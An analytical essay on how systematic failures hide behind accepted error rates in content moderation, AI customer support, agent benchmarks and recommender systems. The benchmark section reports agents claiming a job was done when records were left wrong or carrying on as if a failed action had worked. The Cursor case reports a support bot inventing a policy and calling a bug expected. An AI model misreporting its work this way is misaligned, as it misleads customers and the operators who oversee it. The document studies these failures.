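Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent. If each independently missed 30% of faults, together they would miss only 9%. But Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, and the pair did no better than its more accurate member. Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed because a later study did find a benefit. The reason for the miss probably matters. A colleague may well catch what a daydreaming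 reviewer overlooked, but two Americans will both read 03/04 as March 4. Pairing an American with an Irish reviewer, who would read it as 3 April, would help more with the date fault than adding a third American.

The evidence for rotating staff is indirect, because neither Becker and colleagues nor Dewis and colleagues tested whether rotation reduces misses. If mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets, shorter shifts and more varied work should help. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when someone needs a break. Payment is another option, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned more than others.

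Changing how reviewers see the AI's answer helps reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. Prompts to think harder are less reliable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. The group prompted about the plan's assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and the group given "what if" prompts overlooked the most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports more success from splitting a question into parts that people answered without seeing the model's answer, which did not produce the same overreliance.

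None of this helps when the conversation lacks the information needed to expose the fault. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The retailer's best option may therefore be to make checking easier. It could display the purchase date from the order record, with the month spelled out, next to each conversation. A reviewer who reads 03/04 as March 4 would then see that the customer bought the shoes on April 3. The retailer would have reason to show the order record even if it didn't suspect a problem with dates, because reviewers can use the record to check many other kinds of answer.

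## What has content moderation shown?

Social media companies run real error-tolerant deployments, far larger than the invented retailer's, and publish figures about their mistakes. Content moderation is therefore a good test of whether an accepted error rate hides failures that share a cause.

### The errors Meta accepts

In the third quarter of 2025, people posted hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, removed less than 1% of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of its removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. It also puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content. The two error rates describe the same mistakes, first as a share of removals and then as a share of everything posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy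 enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to more than 570,000 a day.

Meta tracks this total and has tried to lower it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a cut of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes since the effort began early that year. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

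The method has the same strengths and weaknesses as the retailer's monthly reviews. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content Meta acted on, and the company calculates a 95% range from their labels. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. This protects against one labeler's mistake, but not against a misreading that all three share. Because the samples include only content Meta acted on, they can't reveal violations it missed.

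Meta tracks missed violations by estimating their prevalence, and the estimates depend heavily on who labels the content. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. If the content stayed the same, either the earlier labelers had overlooked about a third of the violations or the new training had changed what counted as a violation.

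Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence and language models to find more violations. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to language models closing gaps in enforcement. The improvement may well be real, but Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes. If the enforcing model and the measuring model both overlook a violating post, it would count as harmless.

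Meta has disclosed one clear systematic failure. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company calls "a very brief period". Someone evidently noticed the increase and traced it to the bug, so the accepted error rate did not hide this failure from Meta. The company doesn't say when the bug occurred, what kind of content it affected or how it was found. The public learned of it on March 19, 2026, eleven weeks after the quarter ended.

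Outsiders could hardly have found the bug in the quarterly figures. Suppose precision was 90% before the bug doubled wrongful removals for one week. At the previous quarter's rate, that would have caused about four million extra wrongful removals but lowered precision for the whole quarter only to 89.3%. A daily count of wrongful removals would have shown a spike that week.

### Europe's new accuracy figures

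The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report on their moderation. Since July 2025, a common template has required them to give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems, overall and for each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025.

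The last column in the table below is a calculation from the other three, explained after it.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no possible value |
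| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

In Facebook's row, accuracy is 1.00 even though the software misses nearly half of all violations, because violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a recall of 0.52 means the software removes 520 of them and misses 480. A precision of 0.96 means it also removes about 22 harmless posts. That makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00.

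For a set of items in which a share v breaks the rules, with precision P and recall R, the general relation is

1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The first term in the brackets counts missed violations and the second counts wrongful removals. For Facebook, the expression in brackets equals 0.50, so its accuracy rounds to 1.00 whenever violations make up less than about 1% of posts.

Solving for v gives the share of violating items in the set that each platform apparently evaluated. For TikTok, the brackets come to 0.085 and the error rate is 0.082, so about 96% of the items must have been violations. That share is implausibly high for all of TikTok's videos, so the company probably evaluated its software on videos that were already under suspicion. If so, its recall of 94% doesn't cover violations that never came under suspicion. Facebook's recall of 0.52 is among the lowest in the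 table, but it seems to describe close to all posts, which would make it one of the more informative figures.

This calculation assumes that a platform computed all three figures from the same items. Snapchat can't have done so, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, but it reported 84%.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its software misses 99.85% of violations in user content. That is hard to reconcile with Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the preceding six months and credits automated systems with detecting the overwhelming majority of violating content. The report gives no recall for YouTube, but it does give the violative view rate, which is the estimated share of video views that go to rule-breaking videos. In the second quarter of 2025, that rate was 0.14–0.15%,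 or 0.0014–0.0015 as a fraction.

YouTube may therefore have entered its view rate in the field for recall. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube submitted ranges in this part of the template, and Google also gives the view rate as a range. The match could still be a coincidence. If YouTube did enter its view rate, a low figure is good, whereas low recall would be bad, and averaging the figure with the 0.9996 for ads would be meaningless.

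Meta reports 96% precision for Facebook's automated moderation in the EU and about 90% for most enforcement worldwide, which includes decisions by human reviewers. The gap doesn't show that the software is more precise than people, because the two figures also cover different content.

Breaking results down by language can expose failures that an average hides, like the one affecting the retailer's Irish customers. Using human judgments of a random sample of users' contributions to Google Maps, Google found that automated moderation was 88% accurate overall. Accuracy was 94% for Norwegian and Greek, but only 76% for Irish and 72% for Maltese. The breakdown exposed this gap because the errors happened to vary by language, the category the regulator used.

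However, platforms complied poorly with that part of the template. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only seven languages. Outsiders can't easily use individual decisions instead. Platforms must also file each decision in a public database, but YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, and the database holds only 170,000. X took a median of 31 days to file its decisions.

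### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are the most obvious way for affected people to alert an operator to mistakes. In the first two years of the DSA, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* reports that 30% of 165 million internal appeals ended in a reversal.

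It would be wrong to conclude that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and someone who knows that a post broke no rule has more reason to do so than a spammer who expected the removal. But plenty of wronged users also give up or never learn that they could complain. If a is the share of decisions that people appeal, r the share of those that the platform got wrong, and u the share it got wrong among the rest, then

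Overall error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Appeals can be used to estimate r but not u. Google Shopping, which moderates product listings, is an extreme case. In the first half of 2025, EU users appealed fewer than 0.07% of its automated actions, and Google overturned 71% of the appealed decisions it closed. Neither the 71% nor the tiny share of all actions that Google overturned is a good guide to the overall error rate, because more than 99.9% of the decisions drew no appeal.

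The estimate of r may also be off, because whoever decides the appeal can repeat the original mistake. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent bodies, which hear disputes after an internal appeal fails, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, out of more than 1,800 involving large platforms. These cases come from an even smaller and more determined group of users. The bodies also need to see the post. The Sun (Malaysia) (2025) reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received no content from YouTube in most of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube replied that the body lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data.

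Changes in a platform's number of appeals over time are more useful than the number at any one time. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a jump in late 2024, when Meta took 66.6 million actions against nudity and sexual content in one quarter, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users might have posted more of it, Meta's software might have become better at finding it, or the software might have started blocking innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed flat, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were wrong.

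The number of appeals alone showed nothing unusual. The successful appeals don't establish a systematic failure, because if Meta had removed twice as many posts with the same precision as before, it would also have made twice as many mistakes. The published data can't distinguish a systematic failure from an increase in removals, and Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on safety data at the design company Canva, argues that it never could.

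Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals describe what a system did, but that a person has to compare its decisions with the rules to find out whether they were right. Precision, recall and prevalence are measured this way. He notes that in 2019 a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall, and warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook was noncommittal, although it already used such measures internally.

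Two of his complaints now need updating. He writes that Meta publishes no estimate of its own precision, but Meta has published one since December 2025. He also calls the DSA's one relevant requirement, for "indicators of accuracy" of automated moderation, essentially meaningless in practice. The new template improves on that vague phrase by replacing it with three named metrics, but platforms evidently still don't calculate them on comparable sets of content, since TikTok and Facebook reported such different populations. The requirement also covers only automated systems, so the reported metrics can't be used to tell whether replacing a human reviewer with a language model makes moderation better or worse.

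### Language models take over from reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use the new systems only where they consistently beat its existing methods, and to keep people involved in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against losing an account.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reports that sources told the Financial Times the main motive was to save billions of dollars to help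 fund Meta's spending on AI. Meta denies this.

In its defense, Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. If both figures hold in everyday use, the change reduces both kinds of error. The improvement is modest, though, since the models would make 870 mistakes where people would have made 1,000.

The average doesn't show how those 870 mistakes are distributed. Because a single model repeats its mistakes, many of them could concern the same political slogan, and 870 mistakes about one slogan would do more damage than 1,000 unrelated ones. Changing the model can also change the pattern immediately. Heise online reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in July and in November, so it is unclear which model they describe.

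Publishing the tests would settle much of this. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for that in March. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the potential for fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they want Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to audit the models' real performance regularly.

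Some Meta employees complained to the Financial Times that the company's AI moderation models blocked or hid harmless posts and that the metrics for judging performance were inadequate, according to heise online. Meta rejects this. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider also thought there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

In November, other employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee had repeatedly tried to contact teams about an issue, only to find that they no longer existed. Losing staff affects how long it takes to explain a failure, because even when a user notices a wrongful removal within minutes, someone who knows the system still has to find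 the cause. The employees also said that the models struggle with nuance, especially outside English, which, if true, would be a systematic failure.

These are accounts from a few unnamed employees, and Meta disputes them. It told the Guardian that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, that claims of politically motivated enforcement are baseless, and that users can appeal. No public information so far settles whether the employees' description or Meta's percentages are accurate. Both could be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while making more in Portuguese.

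Numbers from outside groups are hard to interpret too. Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can count only the takedowns it hears about, so publicity about wrongful bans would raise its count even if Meta's error rate stayed the same.

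### Who noticed the wrongful restrictions

When a platform wrongly shuts down an account, the owner usually notices at once, but getting the operator to notice is much harder. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, without success until the newspaper intervened.

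The five cases the newspaper raised show that an appeal can fail to bring a mistake to anyone's attention. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts, so the cases are not evidence that language models make worse decisions. Constantin describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated, although Meta promised in the same month that people would keep a key role in such appeals. We don't know whether the bans shared a cause, but the hackers are at least part of the explanation in Rodney's case. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

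Political pages got attention faster that autumn. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. Organizers noticed immediately. Meta restored the account after about 90 minutes, though its administrators could not get in for several hours. Wallace recounts that Meta took longer to explain the suspension. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down.

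If the second explanation is right, the mistake came from a rule about suspicious traffic, and the language models that now review posts were not involved. Such a rule could still fail systematically, because it would tend to affect accounts when they attract the most activity. The coalition said it had received reports that other posts about the protest and early voting were restricted, but those reports don't establish that the same rule was responsible. A Senate candidate in Florida also lost a page that autumn, and Meta again blamed an automated error.

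The dispute in Brazil is more serious because the errors seemed to favor one side. President Lula's campaign complained to the country's electoral court on October 10, two weeks before the runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro. In that petition and later filings, it said that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts, and that automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into comments calling him a future president. The Portuguese word for prisoner, "presidiário", looks a lot like the word for president. The campaign noticed the faults, but there is no public information about when they began, so we don't know how long they went undetected.

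On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay a daily fine of about $98,000. Meta denied treating them unequally, blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever software restricted a campaign's advertising account. However, a Brazilian newspaper reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

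A technical error can easily affect one candidate more than another, for example if a translation model confuses two words that people use mainly about one of them. So even if the errors differed between candidates, as Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued, that wouldn't by itself undermine Meta's explanation, as they thought it did. Such an error would be a systematic failure. The public evidence doesn't show a strategic failure, which would require that the model benefited from treating the candidates differently. But the prosecutors were right to ask for a breakdown by candidate, since an average over all political content would hide such a difference. They told the court that Meta had still not fully explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate.

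All of these mistakes harmed someone who knew about it and could complain, and the political ones harmed people with lawyers, journalists and millions of supporters. Missed violations are less likely to prompt complaints, because a scammer whose message gets through has no reason to report it and the victim may find out only after losing money. Meta says that in early tests, the new AI found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which any existing review team had caught. It also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The login scams had been getting past Meta's reviewers for an unknown length of time before the more capable model found them.

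## What has customer support shown?

A customer who gets a wrong answer from a support assistant may not notice the error and may leave the chat satisfied, in which case the usual measures of support quality count the conversation as a success. When Meta wrongly removes a post, by contrast, the author can see that it is gone.

### How support teams count success

Support teams commonly track three measures. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a human agent taking over, so it rises when a customer gives up before reaching a person. The resolution rate is the share in which the assistant supposedly solved the customer's problem. Satisfaction scores come from surveys after the chat. They depend on who chooses to respond, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to give a low score.

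The resolution rate, which seems the best of the three, depends on how the software decides that a problem is solved. Fin, Intercom's assistant, largely relies on the customer's silence. Replying to a client called Kelsea in the Intercom forum thread *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, a support engineer said that a good rate generally starts at around 30–50%, and that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer clicks "that helped" or leaves without asking anything else. A user replying to bosbeest's thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, gave the waiting time in Intercom's published rule as 24 hours.

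Intercom also charges per resolution. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a client writing as bosbeest complained about how Intercom assumes success. Intercom's staff replied that they bill for a conversation when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. They also withdrew an earlier statement that a conversation wouldn't count if a human colleague replied after Fin.

If the retailer used Fin's rule, a customer who was wrongly told "30 days" and closed the chat would count as helped the next day, and so would a customer who gave up in disgust.

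Silence often does mean that the answer was fine, since customers rarely write back to thank software for telling them a delivery date. The user post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) says that Intercom also cancels a resolution if the customer later reopens the conversation, but that this misses anyone who emails or phones three days later.

Intercom has responded to some of this. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a client asked for a count of customers who come back after an assumed resolution, and the forum now lists the request as released. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* also defines resolution more strictly, requiring the assistant to confirm the outcome with the customer. Confirmation would reveal the customers who gave up, but it would do little for the customer who believes the 30-day answer, because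 that customer would confirm it.

### A flat rate while wrong answers double

Suppose half of the retailer's customers leave without asking for more help, whether the answer they got was right or wrong. A faulty update then raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 10%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 50,000 | 100,000 |
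| Resolved on paper, right answer | 475,000 | 450,000 |
| Resolved on paper, wrong answer | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Reported resolution rate | 50% | 50% |

Let w be the share of wrong answers, a the share of correctly answered customers who leave quietly, and b the share of wrongly answered customers who do. Then

Resolution rate = (1 − w) × a + w × b

When w rises, the rate changes by the increase times (b − a), so extra errors affect the rate only to the extent that customers react to them. If just 20% of wrongly answered customers left quietly, the rate would drop from 48.5% to 47%, far more than chance would produce over a million conversations.

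The resolution rate can even rise when answers get worse. A customer wrongly told that it's too late to return an item tends to end the conversation, while one correctly told that returns are still possible goes on to ask about labels and refunds. If 60% of customers who got a wrong answer left quietly, the update would raise the resolution rate from 50.5% to 51%.

The alternative is to check the answers themselves. A million conversations a month is too many for people to read, but vendors now sell software that scores every transcript. This removes sampling error, but software that reads only the transcript can't catch the date fault or the outdated return period, because it would need the order records and current policies to do so.

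### Air Canada's refund advice

The best-known support failure left a public record because it went to a tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a small-claims dispute over a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people flying because of a death in the family. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could book first and apply for the lower fare afterward. Airline employees later told him that Air Canada did not allow this.

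Moffatt talked to Air Canada's chatbot on November 11, 2022, and claimed a refund on November 17, according to Hong and Foster's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the airline refused and that he kept trying for another two and a half months. In February 2023 he sent a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still didn't pay. On February 14, 2024, the tribunal held the airline to the chatbot's advice.

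The customer noticed this fault, and the airline acknowledged it about three months after the conversation. Nobody outside Air Canada knows how long the fault went undetected, because the public accounts don't establish when the chatbot began giving this advice. The accounts also don't show whether the fault was isolated. If the chatbot was repeating a stored answer, everyone who asked the same question would have received it, and some of them would have had their claims refused without having kept a screenshot.

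Under Fin's rule, this conversation would have counted as resolved within a day, because Moffatt got an answer, left and bought a ticket. He came back six days later with a refund claim, which wouldn't have reopened the chat or canceled the resolution. The evidence of the error was in another department, where staff who knew the real policy were refusing a claim that the chatbot had encouraged. If several such claims had arrived in a month, someone comparing them might well have asked where customers were getting the idea. A reviewer reading the chat could also have caught the error by checking the answer against the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot had pointed Moffatt to.

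### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor, the coding company that retrains its Composer model on users' responses, had a much shorter episode in April 2025. A user found that logging in on one computer ended the session on any other, and emailed support. A reply signed "Sam" said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", a policy that did not exist. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that the user did not know Sam was a bot.

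The user posted about it on Reddit, where other programmers took the reply as confirmation of a real change. Many of them work on several machines, and some canceled their subscriptions. Fortune reported that the complaint, the spread of the news and the cancellations all happened within a week.

A customer noticed here too, and publicity got the company's attention within days. It helped that the invented rule affected something programmers do all the time, and that they had a busy forum where they could complain. Fortune reports that more than one customer received the explanation, but the detailed account is based on one email, so it is hard to say how often the bot repeated the claim.

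The reply also hid a second problem. Users were losing their sessions, and support called this "expected behavior". A customer who believes that has no reason to report a bug, so a support bot that explains faults away can prevent the complaints that would have led engineers to them. Here the made-up rule was unpopular enough to prompt complaints instead. If the bot had blamed the user's internet connection, the user might not have pursued the problem.

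### Meta's support assistant and 20,000 accounts

The best-documented case of 2026, which Tangermann (2026) recounts in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, was much larger. In March, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could help people who had lost access to their accounts. Hackers asked it to use their own email addresses for other people's accounts, and then they reset the passwords.

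Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a bug in a separate piece of code, which didn't check whether the email address belonged to the account. The company's lawyer wrote that the AI tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". Once hackers had the link, they could get into any account whose owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

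The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach at Meta, and dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, 44 days later. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the flaw, and had an explanation ready for regulators by June 5. The number of victims may be somewhat lower. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 people there was an upper bound, because some of them may have been real owners resetting their own passwords. However, Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives the total as "at least" 20,225.

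The hackers noticed the flaw long before Meta did. Some of them shared videos and instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. The accounts they reportedly took included the Obama White House's. Tangermann cites messages seen by the news site 404 Media that suggest the flaw had existed for several months. If so, the real lag was longer than 44 days. At least one victim, the former Meta researcher Jane Wong, wrote publicly that her password had changed without her knowledge. Meta didn't say in its letter whether complaints like hers, press inquiries or its own monitoring led it to the flaw.

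This failure was systematic, since one missing check caused thousands of wrong resets. It also shows how badly the usual support measures can fail. The account owner, who had reason to complain, was not in the conversation, and each hijacking would have looked like excellent service because someone asked for a link, received it without a human agent's help and left satisfied.

Meta could have caught it almost at once with a different measure. It stored the correct email address for each account, so it could have counted the resets sent to any other address. According to Meta, the tool should have rejected every such request, so any count above zero would have revealed a problem without anyone reviewing transcripts or estimating an error rate.

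The case also shows how a deployment can stop being error-tolerant without anyone deciding that it should. A wrong answer about delivery dates does little harm. Once a company lets the same kind of assistant reset passwords, the harm from its worst single decision (ρ in Christiano's argument for low-stakes settings) becomes much greater, even if its average decision is as harmless as before.

### Why public complaints are thin evidence

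These cases became public because someone had a screenshot, a popular forum or a famous account. In the Air Canada and Cursor cases, the fault came to light because one customer complained persistently or in the right place. The cases show how faults are discovered, but nobody can use them to estimate how many faults never were.

Suppose one wrongly answered customer in 100,000 makes the matter public. If a fault affects 4,000 customers, the chance that the public hears about it is

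1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^4,000 ≈ 4%

The one in 100,000 chance is invented, but any similar figure would leave most faults of that size unknown. The true chance also varies with the kind of fault. Customers easily notice an airline's refusal to pay or a changed password, so the news will overrepresent such cases compared with those like the retailer's shoe customers, who have nothing to show a journalist.

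### Tests that repeat each task

Benchmarks can detect errors that no customer complains about. In τ-bench and its successors, a language model plays the customer while the model under test answers, looks things up and changes records in a mock database. The grader then checks whether the database is in the right state. Researchers repeat each task several times and report pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds in all k attempts.

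Repeating tasks helps to separate occasional errors from consistent ones. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task were equally hard and each failure were independent, it would have completed about 2% on all eight (0.61^8). If it always failed the same tasks and always completed the rest, the figure would have stayed at 61%. Its failures were therefore a mixture of occasional and consistent errors.

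Newer models do much better on those tasks, so Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) made a harder set in *τ-Knowledge*. The model works for a fictional bank and has to find the rules in 698 documents. At launch, the best system completed 25.5% of tasks on one try, and none completed more than 13.4% on all four tries. Giving models the right documents in advance raised the best one-try score only to 39.7%, so they were also misapplying rules they had been given.

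One of their failure types resembles the Meta case. After an agent filed a dispute over a card payment, the bank's system showed it as still under review. The customer then claimed that all the disputes had been approved, and many agents paid out the credits without checking. Trusting customers like this accounted for about 4% of failures, and unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching for about 23%.

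Scores have risen since. Sierra, which created the tests and also sells support agents, reported in *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on one try and 20.6% on all four tries. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times in a row on only 2% of them. More recently, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max in first place with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The benchmark publishes a single score for each model, which doesn't show whether a model fails half of the tasks every time or every task half of the time.

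The most detailed evidence comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which ran 507 tasks 20 times each. The tasks cover online shopping, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. On the other 52.5% of tasks, it failed about 64% of the time.

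Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, was less consistent. It succeeded in 57.4% of attempts and completed 93.9% of tasks at least once, but only 17.6% every time. The 6.1% of tasks it never completed accounted for about a seventh of its failed attempts, so most of its failures were on tasks it had completed at least once.

Overall scores also hide large differences between types of work, just as the retailer's 5% hides what happens to Irish customers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32%, but it completed 69% of attempts in retail and 8% in car insurance.

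Many of the failed attempts would also have looked fine to someone reading the conversation. Li and colleagues report that agents often made valid changes and ended the conversation cleanly, but left the records wrong. In about 10% of failures on average, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, and it might still report the job as done. More often, an agent failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

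Errors in a benchmark can also distort measurements of consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on airline tasks from τ-bench. They used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. A wrong answer key makes a good model fail every time, which looks like a systematic failure of the model.

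Rabanser and colleagues score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is now the success rate on that task. Three successes in five give 0.04, while five successes or five failures give 1. An agent that wrongly refused the same refund every time would therefore score 1, so an operator has to read this score together with accuracy. Even on the corrected tasks, all the models had modest consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, but severe violations were rare in the newest models.

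These tests simplify how customers behave. The test customers in the study by Li and colleagues cooperate and don't change their minds, whereas real customers may give up or misremember what they bought. An operator can still use the method before customers are affected, by running typical requests 20 times each on a copy of its own system to find any that always fail. But the method covers only the requests that somebody thought to include. If none of the retailer's test customers writes the day before the month, repeating the test will never reveal the date fault.

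## What have recommender systems shown?

A grader can check a refund against a database, but it has no similar record for checking a recommendation. If Instagram shows a woman a cooking video and she scrolls past it, it isn't clear that anything went wrong, because another video might have done no better. She won't complain about losing a second, and she can't compare her feed with anyone else's. To judge that one choice, a reviewer would have to know her tastes and which other videos Instagram could have shown her.

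Operators therefore almost never inspect single recommendations. They watch aggregate measures, such as the click rate or the time people spend in the app, and notice a failure only when one of these changes. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practices, gives an example from the company's app store. One of the data tables behind the store's software had not been updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. The store had probably been giving slightly worse results for months, but nobody could have detected this from a single result.

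### Facebook's ranking failure

Facebook demotes some posts instead of deleting them, placing them lower in people's News Feeds so that fewer people see them. It demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules, posts that its software has flagged as possible violations but no human has reviewed, and posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation.

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes an internal report on a surge of misinformation that Facebook engineers noticed in the feed in October 2021. Views of repeat offenders' posts jumped by as much as 30% worldwide because the ranking system was distributing posts it should have demoted. It also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks but kept coming back until they fixed the bug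 the following March.

| Event | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The bug enters the code | 2019 | |
| Engineers notice a surge | October 2021 | 21 to 34 months after the bug entered the code |
| Engineers fix the bug | March 11, 2022 | 4 to 5 months after they noticed |
| The public learns of it | March 31, 2022 | 20 days after the fix, 5 to 6 months after engineers noticed |

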